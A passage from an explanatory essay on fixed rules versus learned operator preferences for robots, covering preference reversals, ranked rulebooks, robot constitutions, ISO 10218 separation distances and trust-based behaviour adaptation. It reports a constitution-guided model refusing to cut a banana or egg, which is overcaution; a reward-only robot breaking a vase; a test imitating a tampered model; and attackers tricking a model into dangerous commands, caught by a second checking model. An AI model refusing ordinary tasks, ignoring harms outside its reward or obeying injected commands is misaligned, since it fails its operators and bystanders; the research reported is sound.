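Part of that evidence comes from a road-safety problem with the same kind of trade-off as the two routes. In the problem, about 600 people die on a country's roads each year. Programme X would reduce this to 500 for $55 million, and programme Y to 570 for $12 million. When asked to choose, 67% of people picked X. Other groups saw the problem with one of the four numbers missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally attractive. Someone who says X would match Y at $40 million, for example,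 must prefer Y when X costs $55 million. By this reasoning, only 4% favoured X.

X saves 70 more lives than Y for an extra $43 million, or about $614,000 per life. Most people who chose between the programmes behaved as if a life were worth more than that, while nearly all those who filled in a number behaved as if it were worth less. No single ratio of weights fits both results. Slovic's explanation is that people look for a reason when they choose, and saving more lives is a good one, whereas filling in a number makes them trade lives against money.

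Different people answered the two versions, but similar reversals also occur within individuals. In a Las Vegas casino, gamblers chose between a bet with an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and one with a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79. Allowing for possible losses, both bets were worth nine chips on average. Of those who chose the safer bet, 87% still set a higher selling price on the riskier one.

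An operator could easily do the same with the city robot. If asked to pick a route for the acid, they might say "slow, to be safe", which implies they would accept a delay of more than 1,333 seconds to avoid a collision. If asked how long a delay they would accept to avoid a collision, they might say ten minutes (600 seconds), which implies the fast route.

Preferences can also depend on which options are available. In *Choice in Context*, Simonson and Tversky asked 106 people to choose between a $170 camera and a $240 one, and half chose each. Another 115 people could also choose a $470 model. In that group, 22% took the cheapest camera, 57% the middle one and 21% the most expensive. Among those who chose one of the two cheaper cameras, 72% preferred the $240 model, compared with 50% in the first group. Simonson and Tversky think people dislike extreme options because they give an option's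 disadvantages more weight than its advantages. If operators also dislike extremes, a robot could make its moderate drive more popular by adding an extremely careful option.

Stable tastes may still account for part of this. *Extending Compromise Effect Models* describes a theory in which people are unsure how much quality they need and treat the range of products as information about what other customers want. In the same way, an operator who sees a very careful drive among the options may infer that the street is dangerous. But the camera result held when everyone first looked at the same five cameras, so information about the range can't be the whole explanation.

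It is less certain how common such effects are. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences* notes that attempts to repeat some of the classic results have failed. Its 22 studies found that context had less influence when people named a price than when they chose. In one study, people considered two macarons now or three in a week. 43% chose to wait for three, but 88% did when both deliveries were about a year away. When people said what they would pay, the figures were 76% and 88%.

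The proposed explanation is that naming a price reminds people of what similar things cost elsewhere, which steadies their answers. A near miss with a cyclist has no market price, so an operator who has to assign it a number may be as open to suggestion as someone making a choice.

Experience probably helps more. Slovic reports that economists finally eliminated the reversals between bets in markets where people made repeated choices, saw the results and paid heavily for being inconsistent. An operator who has sent out hundreds of parcels and dealt with the damage is in a somewhat similar position. The constructed-preference account should therefore apply best to cargo and conditions that are new to the operator.

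### What to expect on an icy street

Suppose the robot meets ice for the first time, and the risk of a collision triples to 30% on the fast route and 3% on the slow one. The slow route now lowers the risk by 27 percentage points, and the switching ratio falls to 120/0.27, or about 444 seconds. An operator who would accept 1,000 seconds' delay to avoid a collision should want the fast route when the road is dry and the slow one when it is icy. If that trade-off is stable, a robot programmed with it and the new risks can switch routes without asking.

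If ice changes how much a feature matters, the robot has to learn how it does so for this operator, who may mind passing close to pedestrians on a slippery road more than the collision figures would predict. But what the robot learns should carry over to other jobs on icy streets, and its old weights should still be right. If operators construct their preferences when asked, neither the risk figures nor the old weights will reliably predict their answers. An answer may depend on whether the robot offers two routes or three, and on whether it asks the operator to choose a route or give a number of seconds.

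An experimenter could give operators who disagree about ice the same accurate collision figures. If each then switches routes at the point their ratio on dry roads predicts, the disagreement was about facts. If they still disagree, the experimenter could ask again a week later, with different wording and an extra route to choose from. Answers that change with the wording or the available routes point to constructed preferences. If the answers stay the same, even when the robot is doing a different job, that suggests ice matters more to some operators than to others.

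Ghafouri and colleagues recommend checks like these for ratings of language models. For 18.6% of the prompts in their analysis, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. They still see value in some inconsistent answers. Someone who picks the slow route three times out of four may have a weak preference for it, which is useful for a robot to know.

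A further check would test whether one feature has become more important to a person or their priorities have changed. If a hot stove makes someone want the robot to keep farther from the stove but changes none of their other preferences, only that feature has gained importance. If they also want it to move more slowly around people and keep away from the laptop, they have probably become more cautious in general and now give safety more weight. The kitchen study collected each person's answers in one session of 70 to 90 minutes and taught one feature at a time, so its data can't be used for either check.

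The same operator may well fit different accounts at different times, having settled preferences about the parcels they send every day but forming an opinion about ice on the spot.

### When the operator's aims change during a mission

Ice doesn't change the operator's aim, which is to get a parcel to the depot. But suppose the operator hears halfway there that a child is missing nearby, and now wants the robot to search the side streets instead of delivering the parcel. No value of *c*/*a* will produce that behaviour, because the formula counts seconds and collisions on the way to the depot, and searching the side streets only adds to both.

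Stigler and Becker could reply that the operator always cared more about children than parcels, and that the news was a new fact. That is probably true, but it helps the robot only if somebody put finding people into the formula beforehand. Calibrated features have the same limitation. A designer could include a feature for the area searched that has no influence until someone goes missing, but the method only adjusts the features it is given. Both accounts can describe the change afterwards, but the robot could not have used either to predict it from a record of deliveries.

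An operator's aims can also change without any new information. Two hours into a search of a flooded warehouse, an operator who has been protecting the robot from damage may decide that finishing matters more. Sometimes the reason is observable. In the search missions, for instance, people may take more risks as time runs out, and a designer can include the remaining time in the formula. But the operator may just be tired or have reconsidered.

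Tiredness can be treated as a fact, which keeps the operator's preferences stable, or as a context that changes how important each preference is. Either way, the robot needs a measurement of tiredness, as it had for the heat of the stove, and needs to know how this operator responds to being tired. Without both, a robot that treats *k* as permanent will keep protecting itself and dismiss the operator's first few complaints as mistakes. It would do better to treat them as a sign that its estimate of *k* is out of date.

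## Whether rules that mention context are enough

A designer could program the city robot to "slow down with hazardous cargo unless a life is at risk" before deploying it. The robot would then carry acid slowly and rush medicine to an accident without learning anything after deployment. If rules like this can cover every delivery, the strong conclusion that no fixed rulebook is adequate is false, however much people's preferences change with context.

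Conditional rules can also allow for differences between operators. The route example has two operators, two kinds of cargo and two levels of urgency, and a single scoring rule picks the preferred route for all eight combinations. The robot adds one point if the cargo is hazardous and one if the operator is cautious, subtracts one in an emergency, and takes the slow route if the total is at least one. With hazardous cargo in an emergency, the total is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 for the cautious operator, so the robot takes the slow route, and 1 − 1 = 0 for the speed-minded operator, so it takes the fast route.

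### How many rules a designer would need

One objection to rules that mention context is that there are too many combinations of circumstances for a designer to work through. Ten yes-or-no circumstances, such as whether the road is icy or children are nearby, combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. The robot could easily store a choice between fast and slow for each combination, since that takes only 128 bytes. But if the designer spent a minute on each, ten circumstances would take 17 hours, and twenty would take about two years without a break.

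But a designer doesn't have to take the combinations one at a time. Suppose the rulebook has three lines, and later lines override earlier ones:

- Drive at a moderate speed.
- If the cargo is hazardous, the road is icy or children are nearby, drive slowly.
- If a life is at risk, drive fast.

With ten circumstances, these lines set the speed for all 1,024 combinations, with 512 fast, 448 slow and 64 moderate. A scoring rule is nearly as compact, because it needs only 11 numbers, ten for the points given to each circumstance and one for the threshold. If circumstances interact in pairs, as ice and a steep hill might, the designer has to add at most 45 more numbers, one for each pair.

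A short set of rules cannot cover all 1,024 combinations if the right answers form no pattern, so that knowing what an operator wants in 1,023 of them gives no clue about the last. A learning robot would also fail with such an operator, because it relies on patterns in past deliveries. The number of combinations is therefore a poor argument against fixed rules.

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the system the team used at the self-driving company nuTonomy. The company's cars drove in a limited area with about 15 rules. The team estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals, would take about 200.

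### Rules that conflict

Rules can still contradict one another. For example, a car may be unable to both stay in its lane and keep well away from a parked van. Censi and colleagues resolve such conflicts by ranking the rules. They score how badly a path violates each rule, such as by measuring the time the car spends above the speed limit. The car compares paths on the most important rule first and uses less important rules only to break ties.

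In one of their examples, an obstacle blocks the lane and the car has four possible paths.

| Path | Blocked? | Too close to the obstacle? | Crosses the lane boundary? | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | Shortest |
| B | No | Yes | No | Second shortest |
| C | No | No | Yes | Second longest |
| D | No | No | Yes | Longest |

Suppose the car's rules, from highest to lowest priority, are to avoid being blocked, keep clear of the obstacle, stay in lane and take a short path. A ranks last under the first rule, and B ranks behind C and D under the second. C and D tie on lane keeping because both cross the boundary, so the car takes C, which is shorter. If staying in lane ranks above clearance, the car takes B instead. Neither ranking needs an exception for parked vans, because each rule gives way to the ones above it.

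Strictly ranking the city robot's rules does not reproduce what the two operators want. If avoiding collisions ranks above saving time, the robot will accept an hour's delay to cut the risk of a collision from 1.1% to 1%. If saving time ranks higher, it will always take the fast route. Censi and colleagues allow a designer to give two rules equal rank and combine them in a weighted sum. This solves the problem, but it is the cost formula again, and somebody has to supply the weights.

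Someone also has to choose how the rules are ranked. In another test, the planning software received false data showing that two vehicles had appeared 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and were moving towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and needed almost 13 metres to stop. With a single rule against collisions, it swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake before the impact. When avoiding collisions that would be its own fault ranked above avoiding other collisions, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving the wrong way.

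Censi and colleagues think regulators rather than engineers should settle the important priorities, after public debate. They regard only the top priority, human safety, as beyond discussion. So a ranking can always resolve a conflict, but people may disagree about whether the result is correct. For matters of taste, such as whether clearance should rank above lane keeping, the designer could write both rankings in advance and let the operator pick one.

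### Circumstances that nobody foresaw

A rule can only mention circumstances that somebody has thought of. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate this with an example from earlier work on AI safety, in which a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. The robot learns the job in an empty room, and later a vase of water appears in its path. It knocks the vase over because the reward depends only on the boxes.

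A human worker with an equally brief contract would walk around the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield attribute this to the implied terms that law and custom add to a contract. The worker expects breaking the vase to lead to a bill, a bad reputation or at least guilt, although the contract has no clause about vases.

The designer could add a rule against breaking things, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe cases in which that rule would be wrong. The boxes might contain equipment that trauma patients urgently need, and then nobody would care about the vase. Or the vase might be sacred, and the patients might believe that breaking it would anger the gods and hinder their recovery. The designer can add an exception for each case, but only after someone has imagined it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield doubt that anyone could write all of a community's norms into a machine, and they expect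 robots will have to consult sources outside their reward functions, as the worker does.

A single rule can apply to every unforeseen circumstance by telling the robot to stop and call the operator whenever it meets something the other rules don't cover. This works only if the robot recognises that the rules don't cover its situation, and the box-carrying robot would not. Its reward function scores every path, including the one through the vase, so the robot has no sign that the vase was left out. Stopping can also be the wrong thing to do. The people who escaped from the simulated hotel fire ranked robots that froze in the corridor third out of four.

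People who expect to know more later may deliberately leave a contract incomplete, planning to renegotiate it or let a court supply the missing terms. A robot's designer can likewise leave gaps in the robot's rules and have it ask the operator, but this works only when the operator has time to answer.

Unforeseen circumstances are a serious problem for fixed rules in open settings such as city streets. They are also a problem for robots that learn, since a robot trained on a thousand deliveries without vases has learned nothing about them. But after encountering a vase, a robot that learns can behave differently the next time without waiting for a designer to write a new rule.

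### Conditions that need judgement

Even a condition that the designer foresaw can be hard to apply. In a talk published in 1958 and quoted in Harvard's *legal theory* pages, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart concluded that general words have "a core of settled meaning" surrounded by debatable cases. He later called this the open texture of rules and considered it an advantage, because it lets people interpret a rule sensibly in cases its authors did not foresee.

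"Emergency" also has clear and unclear cases. A person trapped in a burning building is clearly an emergency, but a late delivery of insulin to someone with a day's supply left might not be. "Hazardous" is no easier to apply, since it certainly covers acid but may not cover a crate of phone batteries.

Another legal philosopher, Lon Fuller, thought Hart had conceded too little. As Schauer recounts in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008), Fuller argued that the wording of a rule can never settle a case by itself. His counterexample was a working military truck that local people want to put on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but not the kind of thing the rule was meant to keep out. A fire alarm during a drill is a similar case for a robot, because the alarm usually signals an emergency but in a drill there is no danger.

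A designer can avoid such disputes by replacing the vague word with a measurement. For example, the rule could treat a delivery as an emergency if a sensor detects an alarm or a siren nearby. The robot will then apply the rule consistently, but when emergencies are rare, most detections will be false alarms unless the sensor is very accurate. Suppose 10 deliveries in 1,000 are real emergencies, and the sensor detects 90% of them but also reacts to 5% of ordinary deliveries. The robot will hurry on 9 real emergencies and about 50 ordinary deliveries, so it will be wrong about 85% of the times it hurries.

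The rule could instead define an emergency as whatever the dispatcher declares to be one. This is easy for the robot to apply and may be the best solution for a delivery service. But a person still has to judge what counts as an emergency, and an impatient dispatcher may declare one for every late parcel.

Hart observed in the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* of *The Concept of Law* that general rules work only because most people can recognise the acts and circumstances the rules refer to. Robots with conventional software lack this ability. Language models have some of it, so people can now give robots rules in ordinary English.

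### Robot constitutions

Google DeepMind has tried this on a large scale. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) put a list of rules, which they call a constitution, at the start of each request to a model that reads text and images. The model then judges whether an instruction would violate the rules.

Software wrote most of the constitutions, starting from ordinary photographs of homes and offices taken by robots and by people wearing cameras. A model suggested something dangerous to add, such as a chainsaw on a table, and an image generator added it. The model then invented several contexts for the new picture, with good, bad and neutral instructions for each, and wrote rules to prevent the bad ones, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". Context still mattered, because picking up the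 chainsaw to cut a table leg could be right for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler clearing the dinner table.

Next, a program merged the rules into a constitution, leaving out any that repeated or conflicted with earlier ones. In another step, a language model generated a situation in which following a rule would be a mistake, added an exception to the rule, and repeated the process. For example, it changed Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human so that a robot surgeon could operate to save a life.

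To test the constitutions, Sermanet and colleagues built the ASIMOV benchmark, in which people voted on whether instructions were undesirable in context. The table gives the percentage of the model's verdicts that matched these votes. Guessing would score about 50%. For the last column, the researchers told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good but to obey its constitution strictly, which imitates a model that somebody has tampered with.

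| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal model | Model with good and bad reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Two lines about being a good person, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 32 generated rules, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The paper's headline score of 84.3% is the average of the two figures for the longest constitution. With a normal model, that constitution raised the score by only about four percentage points over having none, and a two-line constitution did slightly better. Even four points may overstate the benefit, because the model without a constitution had to answer a vaguer question. The researchers also compared 339 constitutions on the same test, so the best of them probably benefited from some luck. Detailed rules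 helped much more when the model's own judgement was unreliable. For instance, a rule against leaving a fenced area works regardless of what the model thinks is good.

Adding exceptions can bring rules closer to what people want, but it can also make them worse. Five rounds of amendments raised the score of one 32-rule constitution from 79.1% to 86.7% with a normal model, but made the constitution 11 times as long. Ten rounds lowered the score of Asimov's laws from 85.1% to 81.5%.

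In live demonstrations, the model correctly refused to cut a person's hand, but it also refused to cut a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. It refused to cut an egg on the grounds that the egg was a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues treat the banana as a failure of common sense and the egg as a moral question on which people differ. They conclude that no constitution can be perfect and want people to edit the rules for each place. For example, a factory might require robots to freeze when anyone is near, but that rule would make a hospital robot useless.

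The benchmark also measures agreement with a majority vote, so a constitution that scored 100% could still displease an operator who disagreed with the majority. For choices such as speed, the operator's view is the one that matters.

Models can also fail to follow a rule that needs no interpretation. For the benchmark's second version, *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) gave models physical limits in plain words. For example, a robot must use both arms for objects between 10 and 20 kilograms and cannot lift anything heavier. The models then had to point to suitable objects in a picture. The leading models of September 2025 broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases, although they did better with more time to reason, and extra training on such limits helped further. They recognised dangers much better in written descriptions than in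 videos, so a conditional rule about hazards is less reliable when the robot has to see the hazard for itself.

Those models are now more than a year old. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) described a newer model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, as Google DeepMind's safest robotics model so far at following constraints and responding to people nearby, but gave no figures. She also announced a new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a model refuses unsafe actions and asks for human help when it is unsure, so its designers evidently don't expect written rules to settle every case.

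### Safety distances in factories

Engineers who need a guarantee use much narrower rules. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that its models' ability to stop for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a layered design in which the model reasons about safety but separate low-level systems handle tasks such as avoiding collisions.

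ISO 10218 is the main international standard for industrial robots. Its second part, which ISO (2025) revised, covers robots installed for a particular job. One of its methods is speed and separation monitoring. Sensors track how far people are from the robot, and the robot slows down or stops before anyone can reach it while it is moving. The formula for the required distance first appeared in a separate technical specification. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the revision moved it into a mandatory annex of the standard.

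Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, explain the formula and give an example. In simplified form, it is

distance = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + robot's stopping distance + allowances for sensor and position errors

Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot moves at 2.5. The robot takes half a second to react and another half-second to stop, and travels 0.07 metres while stopping. Leaving out the allowances, the distance is

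1.6 × 1 + 2.5 × 0.5 + 0.07 = 2.92 metres

If the person comes closer than this, the robot has to slow down or stop. The table repeats the calculation for other speeds, with the same times and stopping distance. (A slower robot would really stop sooner, so its distances would be a little shorter.)

| Person's speed (m/s) | Robot's speed (m/s) | Protective distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.25 | 1.80 |
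| 1.6 | 1.0 | 2.17 |
| 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.92 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.82 |

The formula is fixed, but it gives a different distance for every combination of speeds, so a designer doesn't have to list them. Engineers can also use it to slow the robot gradually. The robots in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) stop when a person enters an inner zone and run at full speed when the outer zone is empty. When a person is in the outer zone, the robots adjust their speed in proportion to the person's distance from the inner zone. If the zones ended at 1 and 3 metres, a person at 2 metres would halve the robot's speed.

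The requirements also depend on the installation. ISO points out that two robots doing the same kind of job can present different risks, for example if one handles hot metal bolts and the other handles boxes of tissues. The company that installs a robot therefore has to assess the risks of that particular job. *More safety for humans and machines*, an article by the safety-sensor manufacturer SICK, says the revision strengthened this principle. The old standard often required the same level of reliability from safety functions whatever the robot was doing, while the new one bases the level for each function on the risk assessment.

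Conservative rules can slow a robot's work. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, note that ordinary monitoring assumes people keep moving at a constant speed, so robots often stop when they don't need to. Their controller also accounts for whether the person is speeding up or slowing down. It treats the safe distance as a constraint on every movement, so the robot can work faster under the same limit.

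An exception can save time too, but it adds a new way to fail. Robots often stop for passing automated carts as if the carts were people. Himmelsbach and colleagues propose using a heat sensor to tell carts from people and leaving human movement out of the formula when the sensor finds no person. In the example above, this would cut the distance from 2.92 to 1.32 metres. One of their two sensors could detect a person up to four metres away, but the other became unreliable beyond about two. If a robot with the second sensor mistook a distant person for a cart, it would apply the shorter distance when the longer one was required.

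The formula also requires the robot's stopping time. A walking humanoid's stopping time varies with its balance and the stage of its stride, and the robot may be walking towards the person. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) therefore uses the longest stopping time measured in tests, and does not present the resulting distance as certified.

ISO 10218 applies only to workplaces that bar or restrict public access and where the people present are working adults. It succeeds partly because it limits the context in advance. The standard does not cover the city robot, which meets children and cyclists.

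### The advantages of fixed rules

Fixed rules have practical advantages that a learning robot cannot easily match. An inspector can measure a robot's stopping time, calculate the distance it must keep and check that it does. If the robot could change the rule after the inspection, the inspection would prove little. Fixed rules also make a robot easier to predict, and one factory participant valued this in the robot that kept a constant speed.

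Designers can also add detail without weakening the existing rules. Censi and colleagues proved that certain changes to their ranked rules, such as adding a new rule at the bottom, never reverse a preference that the earlier rules settled. A company could add rules about passenger comfort this way without rechecking that human safety still comes first. The ranking also lets a car learn some details, such as how closely local drivers pass parked cars, while the higher-ranked safety rules stay fixed.

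Written rules can also be easier to enforce if something other than the robot's main software enforces them. Sermanet and colleagues tested a second model as a check on seven driving scenarios in which an attacker had already tricked the main model into issuing a dangerous command. The second model caught every such command with some constitutions. But it also caught them all without a constitution when prompted to reason step by step and to ignore claims that the situation wasn't real. In this small test, an independent check may have mattered more than the rules.

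### Which parts of behaviour can stay fixed

A fixed limit is suitable when the robot can measure the condition reliably, when the limit shouldn't depend on the operator's preferences, and when too much caution does far less harm than it prevents. The protective distance meets all three requirements. It depends heavily on the situation but not on the operator's preferences, because an operator in a hurry has no right to shorten the distance that protects somebody else.

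The city robot's other decisions meet these requirements to different degrees.

| Decision | What a designer can fix in advance | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping before it reaches a person | The formula and its safety margins | Measured speeds and distances |
| How much weight to carry | The maximum load | The weight of the parcel |
| Fast or slow route | The cost formula | The operator's trade-off between time and damage |
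| Whether a delivery is an emergency | What to do if it is one | A judgement by the operator or dispatcher |
| Abandoning a delivery to look for a missing child | Perhaps only a rule to accept new instructions | The new aim, and how to pursue it |

Conditional rules are enough for the first two decisions. They can also work for the choice of route if the robot receives the right trade-off for each operator and delivery. The strong conclusion therefore does not hold for all of a robot's behaviour. It is more convincing for choices within the safety limits, where the right behaviour depends on what a particular operator wants and nobody can supply that information in advance.

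## How a robot can find out what its operator wants now

Even within its safety limits, the city robot needs to know how much delay its operator would accept on this delivery to avoid a collision. It can infer this from the operator's reactions, take it from the operator's instructions, or ask. These methods differ in how much effort they require from the operator and how many bad drives the operator must tolerate before the robot learns this.

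### Counting completed and interrupted commands

Floyd and colleagues designed their method for operators who are too busy to answer questions. Operators may not answer accurately anyway, for example because they don't want to seem too critical, as Floyd, Drinkwater and Aha (2016), in *Learning Trustworthy Behaviors Using an Inverse Trust Metric*, point out. The robot therefore relies on what it can observe during ordinary work. Its inverse trust estimate for the behaviour it is using is

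estimate = *w*₁ × *r*₁ + *w*₂ × *r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ × *r*ₙ

with one term for each command since the robot adopted that behaviour. The result *r* is +1 if the robot completed the command, and −1 if it failed or the operator interrupted it. The weight *w*, between 0 and 1, reflects how serious the event was, so an interruption because the robot was slow might have a weight of 0.3 and one because it had hurt somebody a weight of 1.

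After each command, the robot compares the estimate with an upper and a lower threshold, which were +5 and −5 in the simulations. If the estimate reaches the upper threshold, the robot classes the behaviour as trustworthy and keeps it. If it reaches the lower threshold, the robot switches to another behaviour and restarts the estimate. Between the two, the robot continues the behaviour and keeps updating the estimate.

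The method assumes that completed commands satisfy the operator and that failed or interrupted ones don't. Some evidence from real operators supports this. Floyd and colleagues cite Kaniarasu and colleagues, who counted how often people warned a robot or took over from it, and found that the count agreed closely with the same people's answers to trust questionnaires.

The thresholds are more lenient than they look. Suppose every weight is 1 and the operator interrupts two commands in five, at random. The probability that the estimate reaches +5 before −5 is

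1 / (1 + (0.4/0.6)⁵) = 0.88

so the robot would probably class this behaviour as trustworthy, after about 19 commands on average. Moving both thresholds further out would make acceptance even more likely, because the estimate tends to rise whenever completions outnumber interruptions. A designer who wanted fewer interruptions could instead give each completed command a weight of 0.25. The estimate would then tend to rise only if the robot completed more than four commands in five.

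### Searching for a better behaviour

When the estimate reaches −5, the robot can't tell what was wrong, because an interruption for driving too slowly looks the same as one for driving too close to a wall. It stores the rejected behaviour and how long the estimate took to reach −5, and treats behaviours that lasted longer as less bad. It then returns to the one that lasted longest and makes the smallest random change that gives a behaviour it hasn't tried. If it has tried every behaviour, it uses the one that lasted longest.

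The table shows one such search with invented results. The operator is the speed-focused one, who wants each drive finished within 15 seconds. "Padding" is the distance the robot tries to keep from obstacles. To keep the arithmetic simple, every weight is 1 and the robot measures a behaviour's duration in commands instead of seconds.

| Speed (m/s) | Padding (m) | Estimate after each command | Outcome |
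|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.0 | −1, −2, −3, −4, −5 | Rejected after 5 |
| 2.5 | 1.1 | −1, −2, −3, −4, −5 | Rejected after 5 |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | −1, −2, −1, −2, −3, −4, −5 | Rejected after 7 |
| 3.5 | 1.0 | 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Accepted after 7 |

The robot starts too slowly, and the operator interrupts all five drives. It then changes the padding, which makes no difference. The first two behaviours lasted equally long, so the robot returns to the first and tries a higher speed. This is still too slow, but the operator lets one late drive finish, as the simulated operator did 5% of the time. The third behaviour has now lasted longest, and a small change to it gives a speed that the operator accepts, apart from one interruption after a collision. The search takes 24 commands, and the operator interrupts 17 of them. A human driver would probably have understood the problem after one or two interruptions.

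Most searches in the simulations were either much shorter or much longer than this. In Floyd and colleagues' companion paper, the speed-focused operator accepted the robot's first, randomly chosen behaviour in 64% of 500 trials. The robot tried an average of 20.3 behaviours over all the trials, so the trials that needed a search must have averaged about 55. The longest search tried 126 behaviours. Since no command can lower the estimate by more than 1, rejecting 125 behaviours takes at least 625 failed or interrupted commands. If the operator waited 15 seconds before each interruption, those commands would take more than two and a half hours.

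One likely reason for the long searches is that this operator waits the same 15 seconds whether the robot is slightly or much too slow, so the time to rejection is a poor guide to which behaviours are nearly good enough. Floyd and colleagues suggest a search that connects interruptions with their probable causes, for example by increasing the padding after an interruption close to an obstacle.

Trial and error did find problems that a designer might have missed. The speed-focused operator never accepted a padding of 0.9 metres, although 0.8 and 1.0 could both work. At 0.9 metres, the robot planned a path through a narrow gap and had to slow down so much that it ran out of time. At 0.8 metres it could get through easily, and at 1.0 it took a slightly longer route that avoided the gap.

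### Reusing earlier searches

Floyd and colleagues use case-based reasoning to shorten the search. This method solves a new problem by finding a similar old one and reusing its solution. Each stored case contains the behaviours the robot rejected in one search, how long each lasted, and the behaviour it finally accepted.

When the robot has to change its behaviour, it compares its current list of rejections with the list in each case. It pairs behaviours that are at least 95% similar, checks whether the two lasted about the same time, and ignores behaviours that appear in only one list. It then adopts the accepted behaviour from the most similar case, unless it has already rejected that behaviour in the current search. If no case helps, it goes back to making small random changes.

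Storing the search in the table as a case could make the next trial much shorter. If the robot again started at 2.5 metres per second with a padding of 1.0 metre, and again reached −5 after five commands, it could switch straight to 3.5 metres per second, having tried two behaviours instead of four.

| Simulated operator | Average behaviours tried without cases | With cases | Cases stored in 500 trials |
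|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-focused | 20.3 | 1.6 | 24 |
| Safety-focused | 2.8 | 1.3 | 18 |
| Balanced | 27.0 | 1.8 | 33 |
| Chosen at random for each trial | 14.6 | 1.6 | 33 |

All four reductions are statistically significant. The safety-focused operator needed little searching even without cases, because that operator accepted more of the 400 behaviours.

The robot did worse than its averages suggest when it had little experience. It stored a case whenever it had to make random changes, which happened in 24 of the 500 trials with the speed-focused operator. Such trials took well above the average number of behaviours, and a real person operating the robot might well stop using it during one. Floyd and colleagues propose giving the robot some cases before it starts work. A company could perhaps produce these in a simulator.

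In the last row of the table, the robot did not know which operator it was working with, but it tried only 1.6 behaviours on average. Floyd and colleagues conclude that it could quickly tell the operators apart. But since a single setting could have satisfied all three operators, the robot could have done well without identifying anyone. A better test would include operators whose acceptable behaviours don't overlap.

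### When the operator's wishes change

The three simulated operators each had a fixed preference, and every trial ended as soon as the robot accepted a behaviour. The simulations therefore did not test whether the robot could adapt to a change in cargo or urgency.

The later paper *Learning Trustworthy Behaviors Using an Inverse Trust Metric* lets the robot keep measuring after it has accepted a behaviour, in case it gets a new operator or the mission's goals change. In *Incorporating Transparency During Trust-Guided Behavior Adaptation*, Floyd and Aha (2016) had the robot explain why it changed its behaviour. They reused 25 cases from a patrol task with two operators, one who cared about speed and one who cared about detecting threats. Floyd and Aha (2017) extended that work, again in simulation. None of these studies appears to have changed the cargo, the urgency or the operator's aim partway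 through a run.

Based on the formula, such a change would probably make the robot slower to respond the longer its operator had been satisfied. Suppose the robot keeps counting after acceptance and completes 40 deliveries of books, which brings the estimate to 40. The operator then starts sending acid and interrupts every fast drive. The robot would need 45 interruptions before it slowed down, because the estimate has to fall from 40 to −5. Restarting the count at zero after each acceptance would reduce the number of interruptions to five.

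The robot also never returns to a behaviour that it has rejected during the same search. If it rejected slow driving while carrying books, it has to begin a new search before it can drive slowly with acid, so something has to alert it that the context has changed. It can't detect the change from its stored cases, because they contain no information about cargo or urgency. If a designer added both, the robot could start each acid delivery with the behaviour that worked for the last one, but it would still have no earlier acid delivery to use for the first.

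### What an interruption can mean

Floyd and colleagues acknowledge that an operator may interrupt because their goals have changed, but they assume this is rare. It may be common on a search-and-rescue mission. *Towards Intent-Aware Human-Robot Teaming* (Maben, Jena and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated mission in which an operator steers a ground vehicle towards a survivor. The operator first scans the area slowly, then speeds up because the path looks clear. When debris appears, the operator backs away, judges it dangerous and puts stability ahead of speed.

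If that vehicle had been driving itself, an inverse trust estimate would have counted the stop at the debris against fast driving, even though the operator had wanted to drive fast until then. This is a single demonstration, but it shows how one person's priorities can change twice within a mission while the goal of reaching the survivor stays the same. Maben and colleagues are working on a way to infer such changes from the operator's actions, using probabilities that the system updates during the mission.

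Interruptions also depend on who is supervising. Novices step in earlier than experienced users, so a robot could abandon good behaviour because a novice didn't wait to see it recover. A busy operator may not notice a bad drive, which the robot then counts as a success.

A robot could expose some of these mistakes by explaining its behavior. If it says it is slowing down because the operator seemed unhappy with its speed, an operator who only wanted to change the destination can correct it. Floyd and Aha's explanations closely matched the simulated operators' feedback, but real operators would need time to read and answer them.

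The most serious weakness is that the robot learns only from failures. With the 2014 thresholds and weights, a newly adopted behaviour has to fail at least five times before the robot changes it. In an emergency, that could mean five late deliveries of medicine. Even if the robot were interrupted because it had injured someone, the estimate would fall by only 1. A designer could remove the upper limit on the weights so that one serious incident could trigger a change, but the incident would still have to happen first.

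### Giving instructions in ordinary language

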